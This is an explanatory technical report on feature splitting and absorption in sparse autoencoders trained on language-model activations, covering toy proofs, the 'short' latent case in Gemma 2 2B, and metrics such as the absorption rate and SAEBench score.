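# Feature absorption and splitting in sparse autoencoders as sparsity increases

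## What are latents, L0, feature splitting and feature absorption?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal activations to find out which concepts the model represents. At each token (a word or a piece of one), every layer of the language model produces an activation vector, a long list of numbers that mixes information about many concepts. Its individual entries, called neurons, are hard to interpret. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the vector space instead of its own neuron. An SAE is meant to recover those directions by rebuilding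 each activation vector from a few active units in a large learned set.

The limit on active units helps make them interpretable, but tightening it can have side effects. In feature splitting, a general concept breaks into several narrower units. In feature absorption, the unit for the general concept remains but doesn't activate on some cases that clearly belong to it.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

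The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a list $f$ of non-negative numbers, one for each unit. The decoder turns that list back into an approximation of the vector:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The units are called latents. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder direction of latent $i$ and, together with a bias, determines when the latent fires. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder direction $d_i$. When the latent fires with strength $f_i$, it adds $f_i d_i$ to the reconstruction. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero (ReLU) or, in the JumpReLU variant, everything below a learned threshold. A latent's encoder and decoder directions need not match, and in absorption they differ.

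Together the decoder directions form the dictionary, and the number of latents is its width. Bricken and colleagues worked with a layer of 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on it. Once there are more directions than dimensions, many different combinations can rebuild the same vector, and the preference for sparse combinations is what selects among them. Training minimises a loss with two main terms:

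$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,S(f)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. $S(f)$ measures how much latent activity the SAE used, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the price of that activity. (Many designs add a minor term that revives latents which never fire.)

The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents that fire on a token. A lower L0 means a sparser SAE. For example, in an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 59, an average of 59 latents fire on each token.

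There are two common ways to set L0. One is through the penalty $S$ in the loss above. In the original design, $S$ is the L1 norm, the sum of the activations, but this has the drawback of shrinking every activation towards zero. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), an open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models, uses a direct penalty on the number of active latents. With either penalty, the researcher chooses $\lambda$ and sees the resulting L0 only after training, so reaching a particular L0 takes several training runs.

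The other way is to fix the number of active latents. The TopK design in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) keeps the $k$ largest activations on each token and zeroes the rest, without a penalty term. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ tokens, so each token uses $k$ latents only on average. In the paper's experiments, some tokens used a single latent while others used more than 80. Like a penalty, a fixed number of active latents creates pressure to use one latent in place of two, because doing so leaves room for another.

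A latent is different from a feature, which is a concept that the language model itself represents, though early papers used "feature" for both. The SAE's loss doesn't measure whether latents match features, so this always has to be tested, and the match can be poor. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on synthetic data with known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of those features.

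### Probes and scores

Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model, so researchers need another reference for where a concept lies in the model's activations. They usually use a linear probe, which is a simple classifier, typically logistic regression, trained on activation vectors labeled by, for example, whether a word starts with S. The probe's accuracy indicates how well a linear rule can read the concept from the activations, and its weights give a direction to compare with the latents. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

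A k-sparse probe is a classifier of the same kind that uses only the $k$ most relevant latents of an SAE. With $k=1$, it tests whether a single latent can represent the concept. If two latents do much better than one, the concept is spread over both.

Reconstruction scores measure how much of the activation vector the SAE preserves. Some compare the SAE's output with the original vector, using mean squared error or the share of variance explained. Others replace the original activation with the SAE's output and measure how much worse the language model then predicts text. Explanation scores test whether a person could make sense of a latent. In the version that *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite for SAEs, uses, a language model reads passages that activate the latent, writes a description, and then uses the description to predict which other passages will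 activate it. Neither kind of score requires anyone to choose a concept in advance or label examples of it, so both are easy to compute for any SAE.

### Four ways for latents and features to part

Many features form hierarchies. For example, the property "starts with S" is present whenever the word "short" occurs, but also in many other words, such as "seven". "Starts with S" is the parent feature and "short" is the child.

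In feature splitting, several narrower latents together cover one general concept. Bricken and colleagues gave the phenomenon its name after comparing dictionaries of different widths on the same model. With 512 latents, one latent fired on base64 text, which encodes data as letters and digits. With 4,096 latents, three did: one fired mostly on the letters, another mostly on the digits, and the third on strings that decode to ASCII text. With 16,384 latents, there were many more.

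*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a case of feature splitting in a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 0 with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105. Two of its latents align with the probe for "starts with L". Latent 7112 fires on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l", and latent 7657 fires on tokens that begin with a capital "L". The split shows up in k-sparse probing, where going from one latent to two raises the probe's F1 by about 0.08 and each further latent adds less than 0.01. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of a classifier's positive calls that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it catches). This split is harmless because both latents are easy to find, a person can state the difference between them, and anyone who wants the general concept can check whether either latent is active. For some purposes the pair is more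 useful than a single latent would be.

Some splits are less convenient. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that is replaced by separate latents for commas, periods and question marks. Each new latent is interpretable, but the dictionary no longer has one for punctuation in general, a category that the language model may well use.

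In feature absorption, the general latent remains in the dictionary but fails to fire on some of the inputs it should cover. Bussmann and colleagues followed a latent for female words in SAEs for a small model of children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, it fired on "she", "her" and "girl" and on names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, its counterpart no longer fired on "Lily", because a latent specific to that name fired instead. The decoder direction of such a specific latent also includes the general latent's direction, so the SAE can use one active latent instead of two without losing any reconstruction quality, which makes the representation sparser.

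In partial absorption, the general latent still fires on the child's cases, but too weakly, and other latents supply the remainder. Chanin and colleagues produced this in a toy SAE by varying the strength of the parent feature. The parent's latent fired at 1.00 when the parent occurred alone and at 0.22 when the child was also present. If the parent's strength then dropped to 0.75, the latent went silent. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) report both a hard and a continuous, "soft" form of absorption in current SAEs for visual data, so the problem is not limited to text or to older SAEs. *HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for nearly the reverse case, in which a dictionary uses capacity on a shared direction for a family of concepts (fruit), leaving less for the separate children (apple, banana, pear).

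In composition, one latent represents a combination of features, neither of which implies the other. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, point out that a dictionary can cover three colours and three shapes with six latents, two of which fire on any coloured shape, or with nine latents such as "red triangle", only one of which fires. The nine-latent dictionary is sparser, but it has no separate latent for "red" or "triangle". Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, had already argued that a sparsity penalty favours such combinations. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, then observed them in a minimal setting with two sets of two features. At first, every input contained a pair of features, and they concede that pairs are arguably the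 more natural units for such data. But SAEs often still learned combinations when three quarters of the inputs contained only one feature.

Feature hedging occurs when an SAE lacks a latent for some feature and mixes part of that feature into the latent for a correlated one. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found an example by adding one latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents and training it further alongside an unextended copy. The new latent learned to fire on links to CSS stylesheets in web pages. A latent for "rel", the HTML attribute that such links use, lost the largest component of the new latent's direction of any old latent. It had evidently been representing part of the stylesheet feature along with its own.

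Hedging and absorption are easy to confuse because both can affect a parent feature and its child. In absorption, both features have a latent, and sparsity pressure causes damage that grows with dictionary width. In hedging, one feature has no latent, and reconstruction error causes damage that is worst in narrow dictionaries. Shrinking the dictionary to avoid absorption therefore brings on hedging. An SAE can also mix correlated features when too few latents are active. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) puts the right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B at around 200 to 250, whereas most openly available SAEs have an L0 below 100.

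### The word "short"

*A is for Absorption* describes the best-documented case of absorption. Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma 2 2B with a few solved examples of naming a word's first letter, followed by a new word, and examined the activations at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe and looked for the SAE latent whose encoder direction best matched the probe.

In the Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3, which has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 is the match for "S". It classifies words that start with S with an F1 of 0.81. In a sample prompt full of such words, it fires on every one except "short", even though the model can spell that word and the probe classifies it correctly. Latent 1085 fires instead. It responds to variants of that one word ("short", "SHORT"), and anyone browsing the dictionary would label it as a latent for "short".

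Latent 1085's decoder direction also points slightly towards "starts with S". Its cosine similarity with the probe is 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires on "short" at about five times the magnitude of latent 6510 (which must mean latent 6510's magnitude on other S words, since it doesn't fire on "short"). A latent's contribution along the probe direction is its activation multiplied by its alignment, so latent 1085 supplies roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 normally would.

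That arithmetic shows that the direction is present, but not that the language model uses it. To test this, the researchers ran an ablation. They inserted the SAE into the model and added its reconstruction error back in, so that the insertion alone changed nothing. Then they set one latent at a time to zero and recorded how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the other letters. The effect was more than 6 for latent 1085 and well below 0.5 for every other latent.

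Latent 1085 also carries whatever else the model represents about the word "short", and some of that might have caused the ablation's effect. To test this, the researchers removed the component along the probe from the latent's direction and repeated the ablation with what was left. The latent no longer had a significant effect, so the model had relied on the small component that points towards "starts with S" to name the letter.

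Bricken and colleagues say a good dictionary could be used to monitor a network for a specific feature, which might be something more serious than spelling, such as bias or deception. Someone who wants to use a latent as a detector will normally check it by reading the passages on which it fires most strongly. For latent 6510, those would be words that start with S, so the latent would pass. This check can expose false alarms but not misses, because passages on which the latent stays at zero never appear in the sample. Lowering the alarm threshold would help with partial absorption, but not when the activation is exactly zero.

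The detector is also harder to patch than it was with the two "L" latents, because one would have to add every latent that has absorbed part of the concept, and one couldn't tell from the label "short" that latent 1085 is one of them. Someone with labelled examples and a probe can find the gaps, but may do better to use the probe as the detector. On the first-letter task, the probe outperformed the latents of every Gemma Scope SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested.

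## Why does a demand for fewer active latents cause absorption?

If an SAE's latent for "short" also writes the "starts with S" direction, the general "starts with S" latent can stay off, so the SAE needs one fewer active latent. Chanin and colleagues proved this for a simplified SAE and trained small SAEs on artificial data to test whether the predicted pattern appears.

### The cost of firing both latents

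Let $f_1$ be the direction of the parent feature and $f_2$ the direction of the child. The proof assumes that $f_1$ and $f_2$ are orthogonal unit vectors and that each feature is either absent or present at strength 1. An input $h$ contains the parent alone ($h = f_1$) with probability $p_{10}$ and both features ($h = f_1 + f_2$) with probability $p_{11}$. Otherwise it contains neither, so the child never occurs alone. The SAE uses ReLU and has no biases, and its other latents handle all other features perfectly.

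A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption. Latent 1 is meant for the parent and latent 2 for the child. Their encoder directions $e$ and decoder directions $d$ are:

$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \qquad e_2 = f_2$$

$$d_1 = f_1, \qquad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1$$

At $\delta = 0$, each latent detects and writes only its own feature. At $\delta = 1$, latent 1 detects the parent only when the child is absent, while latent 2 detects the child and writes both features.

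When the parent occurs alone, latent 1 has an activation of $(f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot f_1 = 1$ and latent 2 has an activation of $f_2 \cdot f_1 = 0$. The output is $f_1$, as it should be. When both features occur, the activations $z_1$ and $z_2$ and the output $\hat{h}$ are:

$$z_1 = (f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot(f_1 + f_2) = 1 - \delta$$

$$z_2 = f_2\cdot(f_1 + f_2) = 1$$

$$\hat{h} = (1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

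Latent 2 supplies exactly what latent 1 leaves out. So $\delta$ cancels, and reconstruction is perfect at every degree of absorption. The L1 cost does depend on $\delta$. An input with the parent alone costs 1 and an input with both features costs $2 - \delta$, which gives an average of

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}.$$

In the main toy model of Chanin and colleagues, the parent occurs in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%, so $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$. The sparsity penalty is 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with full absorption. It falls linearly with the degree of absorption, with slope $-p_{11}$, so absorption reduces it more when the child is more common. Since the reconstruction error is zero throughout, even a tiny weight on this penalty favours full absorption in a strict hierarchy.

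Part of that saving arises because the proof doesn't fix the length of the decoder directions. The direction $d_2$ has length $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, so at full absorption latent 2 writes a vector of length 1.41 with an activation of only 1. An SAE that can lengthen its decoder directions freely can always lower its L1 penalty by shrinking the activations to match, without becoming any sparser. For this reason, Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, follows Bricken and colleagues in fixing every decoder direction at length 1. Under that rule latent 2 has to fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, and the L1 penalty for an input with both features is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. This still falls as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1, so absorption still lowers the penalty, but the average penalty ends at about 0.27 instead of 0.25, which makes the saving roughly two fifths smaller.

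The remaining reduction in the penalty is geometric. Representing $f_1 + f_2$ with two latents in separate directions gives a penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$, while a single latent pointing along the sum gives $\sqrt{2}$. Dorrell uses the same geometry to explain why splitting continues as dictionaries widen. If two latents with different directions fire on an input, one latent aligned with that input could replace them at a lower penalty. With enough latents, the dictionary with the lowest penalty would have one for every distinct direction in the data, even if those directions meant little to a reader.

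### L0 penalties and fixed budgets

An L0 penalty depends only on how many latents fire, not on how strongly they fire. With the same rates, L0 for the pair is $0.20 + 2 \times 0.05 = 0.30$ at every $\delta$ below 1, because both latents still fire when both features occur. At $\delta = 1$ it drops to 0.25. Full absorption therefore lowers L0 by as much as it lowered the L1 penalty in the proof, but partial absorption doesn't lower L0 at all.

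Gradient descent needs a slope to follow, so it has trouble with a penalty that is flat and then drops suddenly. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes this problem for the thresholds of JumpReLU SAEs. The usual solution is the straight-through estimator, which substitutes an artificial slope near the threshold, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes JumpReLU training this way. The threshold also makes the drop come earlier. On inputs with both features, latent 1 has an activation of $1 - \delta$, and JumpReLU sets it to zero as soon as that falls below the threshold. One fewer latent is then active, but the output lacks a small piece of the parent's direction, which gives a squared error of $(1-\delta)^2$.

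In TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, the benefit of absorption is better reconstruction. Suppose only one latent may fire on an input with both features. At $\delta = 0$, the SAE has to drop one feature, for a squared error of 1. At $\delta = 1$, latent 2 reconstructs both, and the error is zero. In a larger SAE, the freed slot can go to an unrelated feature, but this helps only if there weren't already enough slots for every feature present.

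### What trained toy SAEs do

A proof that one solution has a lower loss than another doesn't guarantee that training finds it. Chanin and colleagues tested this with four features at right angles to each other in a 50-dimensional space. The feature that would later serve as the parent occurred in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each, always at strength 1. They trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty on 100 million such inputs.

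When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four exactly, in both the encoder and the decoder. The researchers then made the child occur only together with the parent, still in 5% of inputs. The parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present, and the child's latent output the sum of both directions. The latents for the two unrelated features stayed clean. Because only the co-occurrence had changed, this is good evidence that the hierarchy causes the absorption. The independent run also shows that occasional overlap is harmless. Parent and child co-occurred by chance in about 1.25% of inputs, but the child occurred without the parent three times as often, and a child latent that output both directions would have reconstructed those inputs incorrectly.

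Partial absorption appeared when the researchers gave the parent's strength a variance of 0.1. With the child present at strength 1, the child's latent barely responded to the parent's strength. It fired at 1.27 when the parent's strength was 1.00, 1.27 at 0.90 and 1.26 at 0.75. Over the same three values, the parent's latent fell from 0.22 to 0.12 to 0.

These numbers fit the $\delta$ family closely if the decoder directions have length 1. With $\delta = 0.78$, the child's latent has to fire at $\sqrt{1 + 0.78^2} = 1.27$, which also adds 0.78 of the parent's direction. The parent's latent supplies the rest when the total needed is 1.00 or 0.90. At 0.75, the child's latent already adds slightly too much, and the parent's latent stays at zero because it can't go negative. An absorbing latent adds its two features in a fixed ratio, so an SAE that absorbed the parent completely would make errors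 whenever the ratio changed. Partial absorption avoids most of that error and still has a lower sparsity penalty than keeping the features in separate latents.

Absorption also occurs when the hierarchy is imperfect. In another run, the parent was present in 95% of the child's occurrences. The parent's latent fired at 1.00 when the parent was alone but at 0.67 when the child was also present, which corresponds to a $\delta$ of about a third. When the child was alone, its latent fired at 0.95 and added about 0.3 of the parent feature to the reconstruction, even though the parent was absent.

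Here absorption has a price. If the child occurs alone with probability $p_{01}$, the two latents of the proof incur an average squared error of $p_{01}\delta^2$, against a saving of $\lambda p_{11}\delta$ in the penalty. The total is lowest at

$$\delta^* = \frac{\lambda\,p_{11}}{2\,p_{01}},$$

or at 1 if this comes out larger. So with an imperfect hierarchy the strength of the penalty matters: a higher $\lambda$ brings more absorption, as does a child that rarely appears without its parent. The formula is better at predicting the direction of the effect than its size. With the L1 coefficient of the main toy experiment, $3 \times 10^{-5}$, it gives a $\delta$ very close to zero. Either the 95% run used a larger coefficient, or training stopped well short of the best value.

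The BatchTopK experiment used a somewhat larger model, with 12 features, because a budget of active latents that is large relative to the SAE can itself lead to wrong features. The parent occurred in 40% of inputs, the child in 60% of those, and each of the other ten features in 15% of inputs. The SAE could use two latents per input on average. It showed clear absorption even without an L1 penalty, because an average input contains $0.40 + 0.24 + 1.50 = 2.14$ features, slightly more than the budget allows. Absorbing the parent into the child removes the need for a second latent on 24% of inputs, which lowers the average number of latents needed to 1.90.

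### What lies outside the proof's family

The proof compares only solutions with the four directions given above, and among these full absorption has the lowest loss. It does not establish whether a quite different dictionary would have a lower loss, and Chanin and colleagues make their conclusion conditional on the SAE learning weights of this form.

A stronger result holds for two features. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, cites a proof from MAIS, a collection of open problems in the mathematics of AI safety. The proof concerns an idealised problem without an encoder, in which each input gets the best possible activations for the dictionary. The best dictionary then has one direction for the parent and one for the sum of parent and child, scaled to length 1, which is the decoder at $\delta = 1$. For larger sets of features that tend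 to occur together, Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists as open the general question of when the best dictionary recovers the true directions and when it merges some of them.

Dorrell gets further by deriving a condition that every local optimum of L1 dictionary learning must meet, rather than looking for the best dictionary. A local optimum is a solution that no small change improves. This analysis also leaves out the encoder. The condition relates the angles between latents to the values that the other latents take while a given latent is off. Two latents that vary independently easily meet it, because each takes its full range of values while the other is off.

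In Dorrell's example of a parent and child, "dog" and "labrador", the "labrador" latent is off whenever "dog" is off, so its activation has no range in those cases. The stability condition then holds only if the two latents have the same direction, which would make them effectively one latent. Some small change to a dictionary with separate, faithful latents for "dog" and "labrador" therefore always lowers its loss, whatever else the dictionary contains. If "dog" instead fires only on dogs other than labradors, the two latents are mutually exclusive, and mutually exclusive latents are stable at any angle as long as each is off at least half the time. Splitting "dog" into one latent per breed has the same effect. On this account, absorption is a form of splitting in which one of the narrow latents covers whatever the others don't.

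The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so it rules out the faithful pair but doesn't guarantee that training ends in absorption. Dorrell also checked it on an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. On the SAE's own training data, none of the about 14 million pairs formed by 3,700 sufficiently active latents broke the condition. Some pairs did break it when he ran the same SAE on other layers, on French and German Wikipedia, or on code. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words was active every time a certain grammatical latent fired, which made the two a parent and child. Because the loss would remove such pairs from the dictionary anyway, their absence on the training data is weak evidence about whether the language model has hierarchies.

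*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that hierarchical concepts give rise to absorption patterns that are partial minima of the loss, meaning that changing only the encoder or only the decoder would not lower the loss. Training could therefore settle on absorption even where a better solution exists. In the paper's example, one latent captures "Border Collie" and another responds to the remaining three breeds.

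### A threshold for a different kind of absorption

According to the $\delta$ proof, any sparsity penalty is enough to favor absorption in a strict hierarchy, so there is no threshold. *HiPACE* derives a threshold, but it defines absorption as the parent's latent surviving while the children lose theirs.

Let $v$ be the parent's direction, with length 1. Each child has the direction $u_i = v + \alpha r_i$, where $r_i$ is the part peculiar to that child and $\alpha$ sets its size. The $r_i$ have length 1 and stand at right angles to $v$ and to each other. If $k$ children are active at once, the input is the sum of their directions, and *HiPACE* compares two ways of coding it under an L0 penalty. With one latent per child, reconstruction is perfect and the cost is $\lambda k$. With a single latent for $v$, the penalty is only $\lambda$, but the SAE loses everything that distinguishes the children,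 for a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. The two costs are equal at

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With $\alpha^2 = 0.25$ and three active children, the threshold penalty is $0.25 \times 3/2 = 0.375$, where both codes have a loss of 1.125. At a penalty of 0.5, the loss is 1.25 with the parent's latent alone and 1.5 with the three child latents, so the children disappear from the dictionary. At a penalty of 0.2, the losses are 0.95 and 0.6, so the children stay.

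This event makes reconstruction worse, unlike the absorption of "starts with S", where the $\delta$ family keeps it perfect. It also needs at least two children at once, because with $k = 1$ using the parent's latent never gives a lower loss. A token is one word, so "short" and "seven" never occur together on it, and the formula gives no threshold for the first-letter case. *HiPACE* states that its theorem doesn't predict the skipped cases that Chanin and colleagues measure.

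The comparison also omits the dictionary a human reader would probably prefer, with one latent for $v$ and one for each $r_i$. That dictionary is exact too, but it needs $k + 1$ active latents, compared with $k$ for the child latents, so its loss is higher at every positive $\lambda$. Below the threshold, the code with the lowest loss is the one in which every child's latent includes a copy of the parent's direction, which this report calls splitting.

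In a synthetic check of the threshold, the observed switch came within 15% of the predicted penalty for all 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha^2$. But that check only calculated the loss of each code on sampled inputs, without any training, so it confirms little more than the algebra. In a harder test, trained TopK SAEs switched within one step of the predicted budget in 12 of 16 cases. In the other four, which all had families of 16 children, the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's own parts.

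The researchers' preregistered test on a real language model, the small open Pythia-160m, failed. They took 50 families of nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and measured how often the same latent was the strongest across a family's members. They expected this to happen less often in families with a higher estimated threshold and had set a rank correlation of −0.6 or lower as a pass, but the correlation was +0.41. They traced much of the positive correlation to family size, since the same latent is more likely to be the strongest across a small family by chance.

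A different statistic, developed later, compares how well the decoder directions match the parent with how well they match the children. Its definition was fixed before it was applied to new families, where the correlations were −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11, controlling for family size. Groups of unrelated nouns didn't reproduce these values. Testing on new families makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the two layers use different versions of the statistic. The test also compares families within an SAE, not SAEs of different sparsity, so it doesn't show any family crossing the threshold as the demand for sparsity rises.

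### SAEs that neither recover nor merge

In Chanin and colleagues' experiments, the SAEs always found either the true directions or recognisable combinations of them. Plascencia's study shows that a plain SAE, with ReLU and an L1 penalty, can do worse. He put 256 features into 64 dimensions, so their directions had to overlap, and arranged them in 128 pairs. He made a chosen share of the pairs nested, meaning that the child feature occurred only with its parent. With no nested pairs, each input contained eight features on average.

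Plascencia counted a run as a recovery if every feature had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, and as a merge if some latent closely matched a weighted sum of two features. He found no recoveries or merges in 200 runs with different penalties, dictionary sizes and shares of nested pairs. The SAEs reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, but with 10 to 28 times the true density of active units. The typical feature's best match among the latents had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to 0.7. He calls this a "diffuse phase".

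Doubling the training length at the most promising setting left the match between latents and features almost unchanged. Another 3,300 runs with a more common training method covered every combination of settings in the original plan and also produced no recoveries or merges. Hierarchy can't be the main cause of these failures, because the runs without nested pairs failed too.

With half of the pairs nested and 256 latents, raising the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.01 also made the activations less sparse. The share of latents active on an input rose from 30% to 48%, which is more than 120 latents for an input that contained about six features. The activations shrank, and because an L1 penalty depends on their total size and not on how many latents are active, many weak activations can add little to it.

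Plascencia suggests several reasons why his results differ from those of earlier toy studies, including crowded features, a plain design that can't revive dead latents, and strict criteria. All his runs also use the same random set of feature directions. Still, his results limit the sparsity argument to SAEs whose latents already line up fairly well with features, as latents 6510 and 1085 evidently did for "starts with S" and "short".

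## How are absorption and splitting measured, and can the measurements be trusted?

To find where a latent wrongly fails to fire, researchers need to know where it should fire, and for most concepts they don't. The LessWrong post *Looking for feature absorption automatically* notes that researchers can't tell in advance whether a language model has a feature for Alaska, and that even collecting labelled examples may be hard for abstract concepts. Nearly all published measurements of absorption therefore use one simple concept, the first letter of a word.

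### The first-letter task

A program can read the correct label from the token, so labelling takes no human judgement and can cover the model's whole vocabulary. The hierarchy is also strict by construction, as the proof in the previous section assumes. The model clearly has the information, since Chanin and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B names first letters accurately for tokens of any length, although it gets worse at spelling whole words as they get longer.

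They used every token that consists only of English letters, with or without a leading space. They trained the probes on 80% of these tokens and evaluated both probes and SAEs on the other 20%. Selecting each letter's latent with a 1-sparse probe gave nearly the same results as selecting it by its encoder direction.

An editing experiment suggests that the model uses these latents. The researchers set the latent for a word's true first letter to zero and raised the latent for a random other letter to its usual activation. With the best SAEs, at layers 7 to 9, much of the model's probability moved to the new letter on average. But the effect varied widely between words, and the model switched completely to the new letter for some and not at all for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, because a word whose first letter is represented in another latent wouldn't respond to the edit,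 but other causes might produce it too.

### The splitting count

The splitting count is the number of latents needed to represent one letter. Chanin and colleagues first train a logistic regression on all latents, with an L1 penalty that pushes most weights towards zero, and rank the latents by weight. They then train a new classifier on the top latent alone, on the top two, and so on up to 15. The top latent is always a main latent. Each added latent that raises F1 by more than 0.03 counts as a split and becomes a main latent too. By this rule, "L" has two main latents, one for lowercase and one for capitals.

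They chose 0.03 after plotting F1 against the number of latents, where genuine splits raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1, and report that any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 works well. A threshold of 0.03 is fairly strict. Suppose the main latent fires only on the letter's words and catches 80% of them, for an F1 of 0.889. If a second latent raises the share to 85%, F1 becomes 0.919, just enough to pass. A latent therefore has to add about 5% of a letter's words to count as a split, which a latent for a single word never does.

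The threshold also separates splitting from absorption. A narrow latent that covers enough words is counted as a main latent, while one that covers fewer can still be classed as having absorbed the letter. The count can therefore miss the most extreme splitting. If a letter had no general latent and hundreds of latents for single words, adding another latent would never raise F1 by 0.03, and the count would be 1, the same as for a letter with one perfect latent. *Tree SAE* (2026), which reuses the 0.03 threshold, partly guards against this by accepting a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 is above 0.4.

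Sparse probes are also somewhat noisy. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reran SAEBench's evaluations on the same SAE with five random seeds. For 1-sparse probes on attributes such as language and profession, two single runs had to differ in accuracy by 0.035 before the difference was reliable. With five latents, 0.012 was enough. Those probes use other datasets and a different score, so the numbers don't carry over directly to letters. But a jump barely above 0.03 is weak evidence of a split, particularly for a rare letter with few test words.

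### The absorption rate

The absorption rate is the original measure from *A is for Absorption*. For each letter, the procedure is:

1. Find the main latents with the splitting count.
2. Collect the words that start with the letter and that the probe classifies correctly, but on which every main latent is silent. If there are more than 200, draw a random sample of 200.
3. For each of these words, estimate how much the model's score for the correct letter, relative to its average score for the other letters, would fall if each active latent were zero.
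4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next latent's by at least 1.0.
5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number of words with this letter that the probe classifies correctly (its true positives).

Step 3 uses integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual activation. This approximates the effect of ablating every latent without running the model separately for each one.

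Suppose the probe correctly classifies 1,000 words that start with S. None of the main latents activate on 100 of these words, and 30 of those 100 pass the tests in step 4. The absorption rate is then 3%, even though the main latents miss 10% of the words. The other 70 misses may be less clear-cut cases of absorption, or the SAE may have lost the information.

Chanin and colleagues set the thresholds by inspecting cases and describe each as roughly the midpoint of a range that gives similar results. The cosine threshold mainly serves to avoid unnecessary ablations, and almost any value between 0 and 0.05 would work, since most absorbing latents have a similarity of 0.05 to 0.15. The required lead could be anywhere from 0.5 to 3.0. For "short", the lead was well above 3.0. They also tried comparing the correct letter with its strongest competitor instead of the average of the other letters.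 The curves had nearly the same shape, but the average, which they kept, gave slightly lower rates.

These choices make a counted case likely to be real, but they miss other cases. The rate leaves out partial absorption, because step 2 removes any word on which a main latent fires even weakly. It also leaves out cases in which several latents share the absorbed direction, because none of them has a clear lead. Chanin and colleagues say the rate probably underestimates absorption for both reasons.

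The absorption rate also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, so it can't cover the last eight of the model's 26 layers. Around layer 18, attention copies the first letter from the word's position to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. After that, changing the latents at the word's position has little effect on the answer, however much absorption there is.

### The absorption score

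Karvonen and colleagues wanted a measure that worked at every layer, and they had found by inspection that in some SAEs most cases of absorption were partial, shared between latents, or both. So their absorption score for SAEBench measures how much each latent contributes to the probe's direction, instead of using ablation.

Let $p$ be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and let $x$ be the model's activation vector. The amount of the concept in the activation is then $x \cdot p$. Latent $i$ contributes $f_i\,(d_i \cdot p)$, the same product as in the "short" example. Let $M$ be the sum of these contributions over the main latents, which the splitting count again supplies, and $A$ the sum over the absorbing latents. The score for a word is

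$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

if the word meets three conditions, and 0 otherwise:

- The probe classifies the word correctly.
- The main latents supply less than the full amount, so $M < x \cdot p$.
- The absorbing latents supply at least a set share of it, so $A / (x \cdot p) \ge \tau_{\text{pa}}$.

A latent counts as absorbing only if it isn't a main latent, contributes a positive amount, and has a cosine similarity of at least $\tau_{\text{ps}}$ with the probe. At most $A_{\max}$ such latents count, starting with the largest contributions. The SAE's score is the average over all test words that the probe classifies correctly.

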